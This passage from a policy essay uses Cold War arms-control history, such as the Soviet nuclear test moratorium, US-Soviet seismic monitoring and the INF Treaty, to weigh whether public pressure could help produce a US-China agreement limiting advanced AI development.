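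The Wall Street Journal replied that Communists could still have turned the protesters' attention from Soviet weapons to American ones. The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983) contains a copy of the editorial and a note from a National Security Council official who defended Reagan's remarks but advised him to say no more on the subject. Soviet agents clearly tried to influence the movement, but there is little sign that it needed them. Their efforts are no evidence either way on whether Moscow would have accepted a limit.

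### How outsiders influenced Moscow

The objection assumes that nobody outside the Soviet leadership could influence it. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista tested this assumption in *Unarmed Forces*, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers. He concluded that foreign activists and scientists sometimes played a crucial part in moving Soviet policy towards restraint, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

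In 1960 even senior Soviet scientists had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to attend a foreign conference on a test ban. But a scientist whom the leaders trusted could take an idea directly to them. This access was very different from public pressure. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists popular activism as a cause of restraint mainly in the United States, and scientists' privileged access to leaders as a Soviet advantage. American scientists had to compete with many other groups for leaders' attention.

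The best-known case is the Soviet halt to nuclear testing from 1985 to 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped underground tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and said he would resume at the end of the year unless the United States stopped too. American officials suggested the Soviets might be cheating with small tests. In October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed letting outsiders check.

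*Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) gives the recollections of Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who looked for people willing to monitor the nuclear test sites. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around both countries' sites. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan in July. At a conference in Moscow that month, von Hippel showed Gorbachev how filtering out the low frequencies in a seismic record could reveal a small nuclear test hidden by an earthquake.

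Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's highest body, had strongly opposed letting foreigners in. When Gorbachev suggested dropping the plan, Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand and may be embellished. In another account, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that Velikhov sought government approval before he signed the agreement. Either way, the Soviet government, which had once treated inspections as a cover for spying, let foreigners monitor its main test site without any American concession in return.

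The seismologists arrived eleven months after the halt began, so their visit can't explain why it started. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) gives activists and scientists part of the credit for the original decision and says the idea did not come from the Soviet defence or foreign ministries. The evidence that outsiders helped to prolong the halt is easier to follow. Foreign parliamentarians went to Moscow in April 1986 to urge the Soviet foreign minister to continue it. In July, Gorbachev promised the visiting scientists that his government would tell them its decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control*. He extended the halt in August.

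Gorbachev had other reasons to slow the arms race. Evangelista (2014), in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, accepts that few observers would deny that Soviet economic decline played a role. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, thinks the antinuclear movement influenced Gorbachev but gives at least as much weight to his personality and his plans for reform. Still, a weak economy does not explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. Scientists also seem to have had some influence before he took power. According to an article in Physics Today, talks between Soviet and American scientists helped persuade the Soviet government to announce a halt to its anti-satellite weapons tests in August 1983.

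### Washington's answer

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for about eighteen months while the United States continued, although the objection implies that the open society should have been the one to stop. When Gorbachev extended the halt, a State Department spokesman said that joining it was "not in our security interests" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). The administration also refused to let the US Geological Survey take part in the monitoring.

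In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and his colleagues say that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House. As participants they may be inclined to think so, but the timing supports them, since the vote came a month after the seismologists arrived. Supporters needed another six years to find a majority in the Senate. Gorbachev could not wait that long because the Soviet military was pressing him to resume testing, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019), and he did so in February 1987.

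American public opinion influenced Soviet policy by giving Moscow a reason to make offers. Von Hippel believes that Gorbachev's advisers had seen the United States as a country run by its arms industry and military, and that the freeze movement persuaded them they might find someone to negotiate with. Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, made a similar argument in Moscow in April 1985. The Soviets were refusing to cut missiles unless the United States accepted limits on SDI, Reagan's planned missile shield. Stone told them to start the cuts first, because Americans would then stop supporting the shield.

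The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently returned from internal exile, gave much the same advice in public in February 1987. Stone and von Hippel had discussed it with him in his flat three days earlier. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a transcript. That December Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty without winning a new limit on SDI. Others had privately given the same advice, so nobody can say how much Stone and Sakharov contributed. But Stone's argument depended on American voters and legislators being free to turn against their own government's programme.

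Evangelista found in *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that as the Soviet Union became more open after the political changes of 1989, activists could promote their policies more freely but were less successful in getting them carried out. A leader who can impose an idea on the armed forces helps the people who persuaded him, but only while he still supports it.

### The missiles in Europe

The West European protests against new American missiles are better evidence for Reagan's side. NATO decided in 1979 to base the missiles in Western Europe from 1983 if negotiations failed. Women set up a peace camp at Greenham Common, a base in England, in September 1981 and kept it going for 19 years, but the missiles still arrived. Soviet negotiators then walked out of the Geneva talks.

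While the protests continued, Moscow could hope that Western governments would cancel their missiles without Soviet concessions, so it had little reason to give up its own. Soviet officials also tried to help the protesters. According to the Wall Street Journal editorial, Denmark and Norway had each expelled Soviet diplomats for trying to influence their peace movements. After the West deployed its missiles, Gorbachev eventually gave up even the Oka missile, which Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, count among his military's most advanced systems.

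Deployment alone did not produce the treaty, though. Talks stopped for more than a year afterwards, and the treaty came four years later under a different Soviet leader. The protests had helped to produce the zero option, the offer that Moscow later accepted, but their failure to stop the deployment ended Moscow's hope of keeping American missiles out of Europe without giving up its own. Campaigners and hawks can each cite this history in their favor, but neither could have achieved the treaty alone.

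### What Chinese leaders hear at home

China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders seem to care what the public thinks of their foreign policy. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. They approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not act on.

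This audience is more likely to punish a leader for backing down than for competing too hard. If Xi promised publicly that China would overtake the United States in AI, he might find it harder to accept a limit later. He could also use nationalist opinion in bargaining, much as American presidents use the Senate. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that allowing anti-foreign protests can show other governments that Beijing is serious, because such protests are risky to allow and hard to suppress.

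But the Chinese government has more control over this audience than an American president has over the Senate. In Weiss and Dafoe's experiments, approval of restraint rose when people read that holding back now would bring success later, according to PoliSciData. The University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018) describes Frances Yaping Wang's research on 19 Chinese diplomatic crises. Wang found that Beijing sometimes uses media campaigns to calm angry citizens and prepare them for a moderate policy. All this research concerns territory, which many people in China feel strongly about, so it might be easier to win public support for an AI agreement.

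There is little sign of public pressure for limits in China. A KPMG survey of 47 countries found that 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. A New York Times article quoted in *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) suggests that the way officials and industry leaders talk about AI may partly explain this optimism. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* warns that optimism and fear can look the same in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

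*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* found that 80% of the students surveyed expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85% wanted the government to regulate it. It also cites a 2022 poll in which 82% of American adults supported regulation. About six in ten of the students thought safe AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. These students are hardly typical, and wanting their own government to regulate AI is very different from wanting it to accept a limit negotiated with Washington. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones.

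In public, Chinese leaders have been more open to limits than Donald Trump has. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by Chinese officials and experts, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. Xi's remark commits China to very little, because a government can keep a system under human control while making it as capable as possible. A country that is behind also has an interest in limits on the leader. But the statements would make it somewhat harder for Beijing to reject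 an equal limit if Washington offered one.

### If China were the leading power

If China took the lead, American campaigners would probably find it easier to win Senate approval, since senators have been readier to approve treaties that require the rival to give up more. The harder task would be persuading the Chinese government, over which American voters have no influence. The United States would also have less to offer, because China would gain less from a limit on American systems that were already behind.

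Pressure on China would then have to come mainly from people its leaders trusted, as it did in the Soviet Union. Evangelista is cautious about applying the Soviet case to China. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and losing ground, while China's has been gaining. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were also rare enough to attract attention, whereas Chinese and American researchers meet often. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected.

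Xi's statements would be a better guide to his intentions if he kept making them after China took the lead. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to develop new types of nuclear weapon, so it had little interest in a test ban. A Chinese government that was ahead in AI might have as little interest in a ban on more powerful systems. It could also count on an optimistic public and on state media to defend a refusal.

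### When the other side follows

Governments have sometimes restrained themselves before their rival agreed to do the same. The table lists five such cases, most of which appear in von Hippel's two accounts.

| First step | What the other side did | Binding limit on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1958: Soviet Union stops nuclear tests | The United States suspended its own tests within months | Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground tests |
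| 1985: Soviet Union stops nuclear tests | The United States kept testing | None, and Soviet tests resumed in 1987 |
| 1988: Soviet Union announces cuts to its forces in Eastern Europe | NATO governments negotiated further cuts | Treaty of 1990 |
| 1990: Soviet Union suspends nuclear tests | Congress halted American tests in 1992 | None in force, though negotiators finished a treaty in 1996 |
| 1991: United States gives up most short-range nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union did the same | None |

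Moscow took the first step in four of the five cases, so restraint has not come only from democracies. The list is too short to give a success rate, and people tend to forget offers that nobody answered. The three halts to testing can still be compared, because the Soviet offer was similar each time. In 1958 both Dwight Eisenhower and the public had reasons to follow, and by 1992 most senators did too. In 1985 the administration saw no reason to follow, and explosions deep under Nevada frightened few Americans. The other side followed when people with power there already wanted to, or soon came to.

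For AI, American pressure is most likely to help if it leads a president to offer China an equal limit that both countries can check. China is behind, so it might prefer that to a race it could lose. Pressure is most likely to do harm if it leads Beijing to expect that Congress or the companies will stop American development anyway. Beijing would then do better to wait, as Moscow could in 1982, than to accept inspectors. The Sanders-Casar bill carries this risk because it would pause American development before any agreement with China. A pause with a fixed end date, which Congress would extend only if China joined, would give Beijing more reason to negotiate, provided it believed that the Americans would resume development.

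Some campaigners would accept even a one-sided pause. If the most capable system poses the greatest danger, it doesn't much matter which country builds it, and stopping the leader delays that system, even if only until the follower catches up.
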